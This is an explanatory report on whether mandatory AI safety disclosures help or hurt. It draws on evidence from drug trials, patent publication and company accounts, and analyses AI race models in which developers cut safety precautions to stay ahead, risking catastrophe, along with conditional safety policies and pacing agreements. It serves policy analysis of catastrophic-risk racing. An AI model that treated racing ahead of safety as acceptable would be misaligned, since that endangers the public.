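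**Length of projects.** Phase 2 trials in the 2010s lasted about two and a half years on average, and their results could take another year to appear. AI developers release new models every few weeks, and the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. A year-old result may still save a drug company several years of wasted work, but it would usually describe an AI model that its developer had already replaced. The AI laws avoid that delay by requiring reports at launch. But an AI developer that waited even a few months for a rival's report could lose its position, so AI developers would probably be less likely than drug companies to wait.

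A drug company with a patent can publish a successful result knowing that competitors can't sell the same drug for years. No regulator grants an AI developer the exclusive right to sell a kind of model, so developers rely much more on secrecy and speed. Copying would be a larger threat to them than to drug companies if the AI laws required them to publish something that rivals could copy. But launch reports can leave out the architecture and training method, so they may show that a capability is possible, which might encourage a rival to try, without showing how to build it.

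Drug trial results are easier to compare than AI developers' reports. Trial reports use a common format, and a trial usually compares a drug with a placebo or the existing treatment. Competitors can also find out which mechanism a rival's drug uses, so they know whether its result applies to them. AI developers choose their own safety tests and risk thresholds, and they can keep their training methods secret. An AI developer reading a rival's report is like a drug company that knows which disease a rival is treating but not which mechanism its drug uses. Krieger found that companies reacted most strongly to a rival's results when they shared both the disease and the mechanism, and he found no clear reaction when they shared only the disease. His results suggest that AI developers would rarely abandon research because of a rival's launch report.

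Rivals could still learn about safeguards, which developers describe in more detail than training. If a report showed that a common way of blocking dangerous requests had failed, other developers using it would have good reason to replace it. That would be closer to the quitting response, though they would be giving up a safety method rather than a product.

The AI laws, like the drug rules before 2017, allow failures to go unreported. They require public reports only on models that a developer releases, not on those it trains and abandons. Before 2017, companies did not have to publish trial results for drugs that regulators never approved.

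News of a failed AI project is more likely to come from disclosures required by securities law. Drug companies used financial filings to reveal many of the failures Krieger studied, and a listed AI developer might have to tell investors that it had abandoned an expensive model. But a filing could report the loss without explaining what went wrong, so rivals would not learn whether their own research had the same flaw.

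## What happened when patents and company accounts became public

Drug companies reacted mostly to rivals' failures. Patent applications and company accounts also reveal what works and what makes money, so a company has more to lose by publishing them. The *proprietary cost* of publishing is the profit a company loses because others use the information. A *knowledge spillover* is what others learn from it, which may save them research or lead them to a better product.

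Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019), in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, describe how published accounts can cost a company money. Competitors may enter a market that the accounts show to be profitable, or copy the product. Customers and suppliers may demand better terms once they know the company's margins. In a survey they cite, 61 percent of private European companies worried that competitors were downloading their accounts, and 48 percent had downloaded a competitor's.

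In a hypothetical example, a company can develop a product for $10 million and earn $15 million from it if it keeps its work secret. If publication lets rivals take $3 million of those earnings, the company still makes a $2 million profit, so it develops the product and rivals learn from what it publishes. If publication lets them take $6 million, the company would lose $1 million, so it never develops the product and rivals have nothing to learn from. A disclosure rule therefore helps rivals only if it leaves the disclosing company enough profit to keep innovating.

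When a disclosure rule applies to a whole industry, each company can also read what the others publish, so a company may benefit overall if it learns more than it reveals.

### Patent applications after 18 months

Until 2000, a US patent application became public only when the patent office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. Rejected and withdrawn applications stayed secret. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required the office to publish applications after 18 months, as most other countries already did, starting with those filed on November 29, 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate to oppose early publication, which they thought would harm inventors.

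Congress softened the rule in two ways. Inventors could keep an application secret until the grant if they gave up patent protection abroad, and 8.6 percent of successful applicants did so in the first three years. Inventors who published early could claim royalties from anyone who had used the invention before the grant, if the final patent made substantially the same claims.

*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) compared 316,563 US patents with applications for the same inventions at the European Patent Office, which had always published after 18 months. This difference-in-differences design controls for the quality of an invention, because each pair covers the same one.

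Hegde and colleagues measured learning by counting how often later patents cited each patent. In the ten years after publication, US patents received 14.7 percent more citations relative to their European twins. Measured over five years, the gain was 5.7 percent, and over three years citations fell. The first few citations also arrived 25 to 29 percent sooner, but some of that speedup is automatic, because nobody could cite a US application before it was public.

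Other comparisons support the idea that inventors were learning from people outside their own companies. Companies already know about their own inventions, and the share of their citations that went to their own patents fell. When Hegde and colleagues used Japanese twins, which are harder for Americans to read, the time to a first citation fell by 37 percent, compared with 20 percent in the same test with European twins.

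The evidence that companies stopped duplicating one another's work is weaker. Hegde and colleagues measured how much each patent's classification codes overlapped with those of patents other companies filed in the same field 19 to 36 months later. Overlap with the closest patents fell by 2.1 percent, while overlap with moderately related ones rose by 12 percent. This is consistent with inventors avoiding repeating a rival's work but building on neighboring ideas. However, the fall among the closest patents did not appear when they compared the patents' text instead of their codes. Inventors also abandoned up to 5.2 percent fewer applications, but that figure comes from a before-and-after comparison without twins.

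Spending on research and development (R&D) rose too. The Act brought publication forward by more in technical fields where patent examiners were much slower. Companies in fields where publication came about 16 months sooner than average raised their R&D by about 4 percent. Hegde and colleagues compare this to raising the US tax credit for R&D by 6 to 16 percentage points. The increase was largest in industries where technology changes quickly. In the 2023 version of the study, Hegde and colleagues specify that the result concerns publicly listed companies. It doesn't show whether the small inventors whom opponents of the Act wanted to protect did better or worse.

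The average also hides declines at some companies. Kim and Valentine (2021), in *The innovation consequences of mandatory patent disclosures*, found that innovation rose at companies whose rivals revealed more because of the Act, and fell at companies whose own disclosures reached competitors. They compared how long each company's applications had stayed secret before the Act with how long its rivals' had. If a company's applications used to stay secret for 24 months and its rivals' for 48, the Act revealed the company's work 6 months sooner and its rivals' work 30 months sooner, so the company should gain.

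Hegde and colleagues point out that this measure has a weakness, because how quickly a company gets its patents may depend on its size or legal spending, which could also affect its research. They instead used the average delay in each technical field. This avoids the problem but gives companies in the same fields the same score, so their 4 percent figure combines the gains from reading rivals' applications with the losses from exposing one's own.

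A patent's value to rivals also depends on how well it describes the invention. Dyer, Glaeser and colleagues found that some US examiners enforce the description requirement much less strictly than others, and that the patents these lenient examiners grant have lower-quality disclosures.

### Company accounts in Europe

In the European Union, limited-liability companies must publish accounts even if their shares aren't publicly traded. A full set includes an income statement and a management report on strategy, risks and research. Smaller private companies are often allowed to publish just a shortened balance sheet. Each country sets its own size cutoffs, up to an EU maximum that for much of the period was around €4 million in assets, €8 million in sales and 50 employees.

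Breuer and colleagues used these cutoffs to estimate how publication affects innovation. A limit of 50 employees affects more companies in an industry that needs many workers than in one that needs many machines. They applied each country's cutoffs to one Europe-wide distribution of company sizes for each industry, so a boom in one country's industry could not distort the measure. They then compared this measure with companies' confidential answers to an EU innovation survey covering up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018.

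Where an extra 10 percent of companies had to publish in full, the share of companies that innovated was 1.8 percentage points lower (the average share was 38 percent). The average company spent 16 percent less on innovation, but the industry's total spending did not fall. This is possible because the average counts every company equally. If nine companies that each spend €100,000 cut their spending in half, and a tenth raises its spending from €10 million to €10.5 million, the average percentage change is a fall of about 45 percent, but the total rises by €50,000.

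Companies with fewer than 50 employees generally did worse than larger ones, and companies with 250 or more spent more in total. Innovations that companies developed themselves became less common, but imitations did not. Breuer and colleagues also separated the effect of a company's own duty to publish from the effect of its suppliers, customers and competitors having to do so. The company's own duty reduced innovation by 2.3 points for every extra 10 percent of companies required to publish. Publication by the others increased innovation, which reduced the net loss to 1.8 points.

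Extra paperwork is an unlikely cause, because exempt companies still had to prepare full accounts for their shareholders. The rules mainly changed who could read those accounts.

Germany provides a second test because it barely enforced the rules until 2007. Only 5 to 10 percent of companies complied before then, and more than 90 percent did afterward, which made the accounts of over 900,000 companies public for the first time. Breuer and colleagues compared local industries with different shares of limited-liability companies. Innovation fell further where more companies had to publish, and this time total local spending fell too. The loss was concentrated in markets with few companies, where some small local monopolists stopped innovating altogether.

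Profit margins and the share of sales from products new to the market also fell. These declines are the best evidence that the harm came from competitors and customers who had read the accounts. The reform took effect just before the financial crisis, but the comparison removes the effect of any shock that hit a whole county or a whole industry. It would still be misleading if the crisis was worse for local industries with many limited-liability companies.

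If a company's accounts show that it has only a few months of cash left, a richer rival can cut its prices until the company fails. Breuer and colleagues cite Bernard's 2016 study, one of several that used the German reform, for this risk of predation and for evidence that compulsory publication harms companies' competitive position.

### Listing when secrecy is already lost

Listed companies have to publish more than private ones, so a company that values secrecy has a reason to stay private. That reason weakens if another law makes the company reveal the same information.

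In *Do mandatory disclosure requirements for private firms increase the propensity of going public?*, Aghamolla and Thakor (2021) studied this question using the 2007 US law on clinical trials. The law covered trials from Phase 2 onward, so private drug companies with mostly later-stage projects had to reveal more than those with mostly early-stage ones. Of the 1,264 private companies they followed from 2004 to 2009, 53 went public.

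Among the tenth of companies with the smallest share of later-stage projects, the rate of going public was 1.6 percent both before and after the law. Among the tenth with the largest share, it rose from 2.5 to 4.6 percent. Across the whole sample, a company one standard deviation more exposed to the law was 1.3 percentage points more likely to go public, a 41 percent increase over the earlier average. The increase came mainly from companies that had published little before and from those with many competing drugs, which had the most to protect.

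The first test included only 53 listings, and the same law gave drug regulators other new powers, so Aghamolla and Thakor repeated the test with the German reform. They found that private German companies became more likely to list than private companies elsewhere in the EU.

The drug companies that listed because of the law later started fewer projects of their own, suspended more of them and bought safer, later-stage drugs from other companies. Aghamolla and Thakor had suggested in an earlier summary that conflicts between managers and shareholders in listed companies might cause such changes. Shareholders who can't watch a manager closely may blame the manager for a failure that was only bad luck, so the manager avoids risky projects.

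When private companies publish their accounts, listing on a stock exchange can also become less attractive. *How Does Private Firm Disclosure Affect Demand for Public Firm Equity?* (2021), a summary on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that global investors moved money out of listed shares and into private companies that published their accounts. If demand for listed shares falls, a company can raise less money by selling them.

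Companies considering a listing also care about when they have to publish. The JOBS Act of 2012 let US companies submit a draft prospectus confidentially, as Anthropic did in June 2026. *Going Public Privately*, a dissertation at Emory University, estimates that confidential submission raised the number of listings by 54 percent, and that the Act's cuts to required disclosure had no effect on listings.

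The AI safety laws probably give private developers little reason to go public. The launch reports they require contain none of the revenue figures or computing commitments that a prospectus reveals, so going public would still expose most of a private developer's financial secrets.

### When voluntary disclosure works better

Whether a government should require publication depends partly on what managers care about, according to a model by Lucas Mahieux of Tilburg University, summarized in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Financial Disclosure on Firm Innovation*. In the model, two companies choose between an old production method with known odds of success and a new one whose odds are unknown but the same for both companies. They choose twice, so either company's first result can help both make their second choice.

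If managers care only about long-term profit, mandatory disclosure works better than no disclosure. Without disclosure, companies can't learn from each other and may try the new method too often. Under a mandate, they try it too rarely because each waits for the other's result, as some drug companies seem to have done.

Managers who also care about today's share price have another reason to avoid the new method under a mandate, since they would have to publish any failure. If disclosure is voluntary, they can withhold a failure, and investors can't be sure what silence means because managers don't always have a result to report. Managers therefore innovate more, and they still publish successes to raise the share price. In the model, rivals learn as much as they would under a mandate, so the voluntary system is more efficient.

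A voluntary system works only if investors and rivals can believe what a company chooses to publish. If they can't, it is no better than publishing nothing, and the regulator has to choose between encouraging innovation and helping companies learn from each other. Outsiders can't easily check an AI developer's claim that its model passed a safety test, so the case for a voluntary system is weaker for such claims unless someone independent audits them.

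The result also holds only if rivals can learn enough from good news alone. In drug development, failures changed rivals' plans more than successes did, and managers would hide the failures. The model includes only what companies produce, so it leaves out any gain in public safety.

Publication may itself make managers more short-sighted. IESE Insight's *When patent disclosure attracts the wrong crowd* describes research finding that the 1999 patent act drew short-term investors to the companies it affected. The effect was strongest, according to IESE, where well-informed investors could predict what was coming and where companies were hard for others to understand. If managers respond to these shareholders, a mandate could create the conditions in which Mahieux's model favors voluntary disclosure.

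### Who gained, who lost and what happened to the total

Neither the patent studies nor the Europe-wide study of accounts found that publication reduced the total innovation spending they measured. Both found that some companies innovated more and others less. The nearest exception is Germany, where local spending fell, but any gains by large companies elsewhere would not appear in a comparison of local markets.

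The same pattern appeared when US regulators put company filings online in the 1990s. Breuer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dambra and colleagues, in which companies responded by cutting their innovation spending and patenting, and a 2023 study by Chawla, in which the total number of patents in an industry rose. Breuer and colleagues suggest that the two results are consistent because the first describes the average company and the second describes the whole industry.

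Patent law probably explains why publishing patent applications earlier did more good than publishing accounts. An inventor whose application becomes public can still win exclusive rights and collect royalties, while a company whose accounts reveal a profitable market has no right to keep others out. In Europe, some companies, especially larger ones, became more likely to patent their inventions where more companies had to publish accounts, which suggests they were replacing secrecy with legal protection.

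An industry can become less varied even if its total spending stays the same. If one large company's extra spending replaces that of many small ones, fewer companies are trying ideas independently.

Breuer and colleagues can't tell whether small European companies lost because they were small or because the rules treated them differently. The largest companies always had to publish in full, so stricter rules forced only smaller ones to reveal more. The AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois instead place fuller duties on large developers. If the small European companies lost because of the rules, the AI laws should favor smaller developers, who can read the large companies' reports without publishing their own. If they lost because of their size, large developers may gain more anyway, because they have more staff and money to act on what they read.

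## How AI developers respond to what rivals reveal

When drug companies learned what their rivals had found, they quit, waited or copied. AI developers can also respond by changing how carefully they work. Safety testing takes time, and a developer that learns a rival is close behind may decide it can't spare that time. A disclosure law meant to protect the public could then make other companies' models more dangerous.

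Theorists disagree about when this would happen. The evidence on what AI developers actually do is more limited. It consists mainly of release dates and prices after three important launches, and safety policies that let a developer be less cautious if its rivals are.

### How knowing a rival's position can raise the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper that reached a journal in 2016, imagined several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and some maximum. Each team also chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down:

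score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 after any disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 minus the teams' *enmity*, a number between 0 and 1, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

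Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose complete safety, and each wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win about 55 percent of the time, but its AI would work only 90 percent of the time, so its expected payoff would fall to 0.494. Neither team gains by reducing safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

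If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that number. If the rival does this, the rival's score is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so a team with capability *x* and safety *s* wins with probability *x* − *s*. Its expected payoff is (*x* − *s*) × *s*, which is largest when *s* is half of *x*. Weaker teams therefore take more risk. The stronger team always wins, and the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one in three.

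If each team knows both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. If it chose a safety level of 0.8, the other team could win with any safety level below 0.5, and it would try because it gains nothing by losing. The leader can be sure of winning only if it cuts its safety level to 0.3, where the other team could not overtake it even with no precautions. The leader's safety level therefore equals its lead, up to the maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the risk of disaster is 5/12, or about 42 percent.

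In this example, making capabilities public raises the risk from 33 to 42 percent. The general formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these risks for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
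| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Public knowledge of every team's capability sometimes lowers the risk. When the maximum capability is only 0.5 and enmity is moderate, the risk is 78 percent if teams know only their own capability and 67 percent if they know everyone's. Teams that know only their own capability are reckless when they are weak, and with such a low maximum every team is weak. Teams that know everyone's capability are reckless when the top two are close. As the maximum rises, it becomes rare for all the teams to be weak, while close races stay fairly common.

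The number of teams affects the risk more than what the teams know. When capabilities are public, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42 to 67 percent, and with five teams, publishing capabilities makes almost no difference. A disclosure that helped new developers enter the race could therefore do more harm than one that showed existing developers how they compare with their rivals.

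Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI teams knew almost nothing about their own or each other's capability, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now test their own models constantly, so disclosure would take them from knowing their own capability to knowing everyone's. The harm from that change depends on the assumptions that the leading teams are close in capability and that being careful slows them down. If it didn't slow them down, they would always choose complete safety, whatever they knew.

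### When a small lead is not decisive

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however narrow its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the same payoffs but added luck. They wrote about two states racing for a dangerous military technology, with AI as one example. A state's chance of winning is:

exp(*m* × own score) ÷ [exp(*m* × own score) + exp(*m* × rival's score)]

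Here exp is the exponential function and *m* is the race's *decisiveness*, which measures how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6, and 88 percent if *m* is 20.

In one model of a race between states, publishing capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them secret only if the race is decisive enough. In the model's main example, the two are equally risky when *m*, the measure of decisiveness, is 6. Below that, cutting corners on safety gains a state so little that even close rivals stay careful, while states that learn they are far behind compete less.

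It is unclear how decisive a lead in the AI race is, but it doesn't look very decisive in the competition for customers. Kimi K3 ranked only third on a leading index of model ability, yet within days of its release Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it could not meet demand. Taboga also reports usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models. The closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64 percent of usage in January 2025 to 23 percent in July 2026, but the volume they handled grew nearly forty times.

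Developers may see the race to build AI that improves itself very differently from competition for customers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus presents such AI as the core of its business plan and warns that the company will lose to its rivals without it. A developer that believes this will treat a small lead as decisive, even if the belief is wrong. The same report could therefore do little harm among developers competing for customers but push those racing toward self-improving AI to cut corners.

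Another assumption in the model is that only the winner can cause a disaster, but in practice every developer releases AI systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions also affect the risk, both sides chose less safety, because each received only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

Researchers also disagree about whether close races are more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a wide gap is safe because the laggard can't catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, supports this for moderate rivals, because a laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals and raises it between bitter ones, because a bitter rival that is far behind has little to lose by taking risks.

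### Openness can close the gap

These models take the gap between competitors as given. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argued that openness narrows the gap. If all developers have the same algorithms and code, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front.

A developer with a narrow lead may be unable to pause for safety work. Bostrom gives the example of a safety method that takes six more months to finish after the rest of the AI works. A developer with a one-year lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a one-month lead would fall behind a less careful competitor. The same applies to precautions that make a model slower or weaker.

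He objects mainly to publishing code and scientific methods. He thinks sharing safety techniques is clearly good if it reveals little else. Openness about a developer's goals and governance is generally welcome too, because rivals who expect to benefit from one another's success have less reason to rush. Openness about capabilities has mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may speed up the race.

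By this standard, the AI laws mostly require the safer kinds of openness, since launch reports can leave out the architecture and training method. Summaries of test results are less clearly safe, because they also reveal something about a model's capabilities.

Bostrom expects voluntary openness to speed up AI progress slightly. A rule that forces every developer to be open has an ambiguous effect on progress, because it also imposes the kind of proprietary cost that seems to have reduced innovation at small European companies. Slower progress might be an advantage for safety, though.

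### Correcting a false alarm

The strongest argument for disclosure is that developers may overestimate their rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the arms race of the late 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961, when it had 40 intercontinental missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

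Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented this buildup by credibly sharing its real numbers. That may be too optimistic. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after it discovered its mistake, so fear of falling behind can't have been its only reason for building them.

The researchers also give an example in which accurate information started a race. The United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite program but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had given the American program low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he made the American program a priority again, and the first American satellite followed less than four months later. These cases fit the theory but do not test it, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

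A similar false alarm is possible in AI. After K3 came out, some commentators speculated that US developers keep finished models in reserve and release them when a competitor catches up. Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms this. A developer that wrongly believes this about its rivals will overestimate how far behind it is, and may cut its testing short to catch up.

Disclosure can correct such a mistake only if rivals believe it, and disclosures can also mislead, as Khrushchev's boast did. Illinois's independent audits, which start in 2028, may therefore do more to calm a race than launch reports that developers write themselves. However, the auditors will check whether a company complied with its framework, not how far ahead it is.

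### Checking an agreement to slow down

Disclosure may also help rivals slow down together. After Amodei called in September 2026 for pacing frontier AI development, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build the tools this would require. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

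In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking firms would limit their own speed without government involvement. In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm advances at full speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but once the leader passes it, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits.

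If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. If it is high, only pacing is stable. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are stable, and the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

The level of risk that makes pacing worthwhile can be high. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the safety threshold rises at half of full speed, and that both firms' profits grow at 10 percent a year if they race and 5 percent if they keep pace with the threshold. If the risk is constant above the threshold, pacing together pays better than racing together only when racing carries a risk of disaster of more than about 5 percent a year. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

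Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that hides its progress until it deploys a model can break the agreement and build a lead before its rival notices. In the example, a firm that secretly races while its rival keeps pace with the threshold gains half a month of development for every month of secrecy. A six-month delay between finishing and deploying a model would give it a three-month lead, so longer delays make cheating more tempting.

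Information about what developers have built but not yet released would best help rivals check that an agreement is being kept, which is a strong argument for disclosing it. The AI laws don't give rivals this information. Launch reports come out only once a model is no longer hidden, and California's reports on models in internal use go only to the state.

Rivals can also agree to exchange disclosure for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* analyzes pacts in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether such a pact can last depends on how far behind the laggard is.

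### An experiment with an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave when they can see a competitor's choices. Paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but they raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

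The data showed no difference in how safely people played when the maximum was 90 percent rather than 60, contrary to a prediction made before the experiment that they would play more safely at 90. Participants' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

In a further analysis of 338 participants, the odds that a player would make an unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an opponent made an unsafe choice as after a safe one, according to the two most detailed models. Players who were behind also tended to choose the unsafe option more often, but this result is weaker because it was statistically significant in only one of those models.

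The experiment suggests that both caution and recklessness can spread when competitors see each other's choices. But every player could see the opponent's choices, so the experiment can't show what would happen if they were secret. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt others too. People playing for small stakes also may not behave like company managers, who answer to boards and customers.

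### What rivals did after o1, R1 and K3

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024. The preview showed that a model could do much better at mathematics and science by reasoning at length before answering, but OpenAI did not publish the training method. DeepSeek released a preview of a reasoning model on November 20, and Google followed on December 19. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, a little over four months after the o1 preview. According to Taboga, R1 roughly matched o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning.

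The quick response suggests that rivals can benefit from learning that something is possible, even without learning how to do it. But DeepSeek had already published research in February 2024 on improving a model's mathematics through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards correct answers, so it might have built R1 at about the same time even if OpenAI had said nothing.

DeepSeek revealed much more about R1, publishing the weights and the method and letting users see the model's reasoning. On January 27, Altman said that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. Four days later, it released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Altman had said on January 17, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would be ready in about two weeks, so its release may not have been a reaction to R1. OpenAI charged $4.40 per million output tokens, 63 percent less than for the earlier o1-mini and about twice the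 price of R1. New small models usually cost less than the ones they replace, so R1 may explain only part of the cut.

R1 may have had a larger effect on how openly its rivals published. Taboga lists three US families of open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron, as responses to the competition. Gemma and Nemotron already existed in 2024, so they can't have begun as responses to R1. GPT-OSS is a more convincing example. Altman said on January 31, 2025, that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy, and the company released GPT-OSS on August 5. Chinese developers also published strong open models that year, with Alibaba's Qwen3 in April, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 in July, and MiniMax's M2 in October.

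Rivals responded faster after K3 came out on July 16, 2026. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place on the index where K3 had ranked third. Google also released new models, including the fast and efficient Gemini 3.6 Flash. Anthropic could not have trained a model in a few days, so K3 could have affected only the release date or the final stages of work. Those stages often include safety tests, so an early release is a concern even when the model itself is ready.

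A release soon after a rival's may also be a coincidence. Andrews and Farboodi counted 16 dates in 2025 on which four leading developers released major models. If releases came at random at that rate, there would be about a 26 percent chance of at least one in any given week. No published study seems to have tested whether developers' releases cluster more than chance would predict. Such a study would also have to account for other things that could lead developers to release at similar times, such as annual conferences and the arrival of new chips.

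Rivals can also learn from a model by using it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and said they focused on reasoning, coding and tool use, the areas in which Moonshot later reported the strongest results for its K3 model. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3, and the dispute is unresolved. If the accusation is true, the three companies probably learned more from a few months of using Claude than they could have from a launch report.

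In all three cases, developers reacted to products, prices and published methods. There seems to be no documented case of a developer speeding up, slowing down or changing its research because of a rival's safety framework. Rivals' reactions to K3 are therefore a poor guide to how they would react to a required report, which contains much less they can use.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

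Some developers have said in advance that their caution depends on what others do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, to check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

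OpenAI could justify such an adjustment by citing a rival's launch report under California's SB 53 if the report described a model with dangerous cyber capability and weak safeguards. A vague report could have the same effect, because a reader who can't find a safeguard in a short summary may conclude that it does not exist. Developers that want others to stay careful therefore have a reason to describe their precautions clearly.

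This evidence leaves out small developers. Moonshot, for example, was too small to be required to publish a risk summary for K3, so OpenAI would have to test such a model itself to find out whether it was dangerous.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish changes to their frameworks within 30 days, so if OpenAI lowered its standard, other developers with similar policies could lower theirs in response. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival limits how far standards can fall, but that limit depends on the least careful developer. In a hypothetical case where OpenAI blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests and a careless rival blocks 50 percent, OpenAI could drop to 60 percent and still keep its promise.

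Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety also depends on its lead, but it falls gradually as the gap narrows.

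As with share prices, a rival's disclosure affects Anthropic's decision to pause only if it differs from what Anthropic already believed. A report showing an equally capable model would remove the reason to pause if Anthropic had thought it had a comfortable lead, while a report showing that a rival was further behind than Anthropic feared would make a pause possible. But launch reports describe models that are already available, which Anthropic can test itself. To know whether it has a lead, it needs to know what models rivals have but have not yet released.

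The prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 takes a similar position. Mowshowitz reads it as committing the company to accept embedded evaluators (outside experts who work inside a developer) while making any slowdown conditional on the rest of the industry joining in. Investors can sue over misleading claims in a prospectus, so Anthropic had reason to word it cautiously.

A month later Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for its rivals. Perhaps it judged that its lead was large enough, or that six weeks was too short to count as pacing. Either way, a condition in a written policy does not fully predict what a company will do. OpenAI likewise shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September over its own safety concerns, even though its competitors were still releasing models.

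If a slowdown has to include the whole industry, each developer needs to know that the others are complying. No AI law makes public when a developer starts a training run or how capable its unreleased models are. Europe's list of models with systemic risk comes closest, though the Commission can delay an entry. Embedded evaluators could fill part of the gap by confirming that a developer had kept to an agreed pace. They would not have to tell its rivals how capable its unreleased model was, which is the information that makes a close race more dangerous.

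## How companies limit what a required disclosure tells others

AI developers have reacted to rivals' products far more than to rivals' reports, partly because the reports contain so little information. A disclosure law sets the topics, but the company chooses the words, decides which tests to run and often has some choice over when to publish. If a share price barely moves after a required disclosure, investors may have ignored useful information, or the company may have given them nothing to react to.

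### Why companies hold back

According to Kao, companies in leading economic models publish everything they know about the quality of their products even if no law requires it. In an invented example, products have quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each company's value equals the score customers believe its product has. If no company publishes, customers assume each product scores 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. Customers then work out that the silent companies average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This process, which economists call *unraveling*, continues until only the worst companies are silent.

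Unraveling stops early if publishing has a proprietary cost, meaning that a company loses value because rivals use the information. If that loss is 10 points, a company that scores 20 is worth 10 whether it publishes or stays silent, because investors value silent companies at their average score, and those between 0 and 20 average 10. Every company below 20 therefore stays silent. If fiercer competition raises the loss to 20 points, every company below 40 stays silent.

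Kao tested whether competition has this effect on drug companies, using trials that began between 2007 and 2019. Kao looked for results in public registries, journals and conferences, and measured how reporting changed after regulators approved a competitor's drug for the same disease. Companies can't predict exactly when an approval will come, so it works almost like a random increase in competition. An approval lowered the likelihood that a company reported its results by 13 percent, a figure that also appears in the published version of the study, *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*. Kao estimates that without this effect, companies would have reported the results of another 1,374 trials, which represent more than $20 billion of development work.

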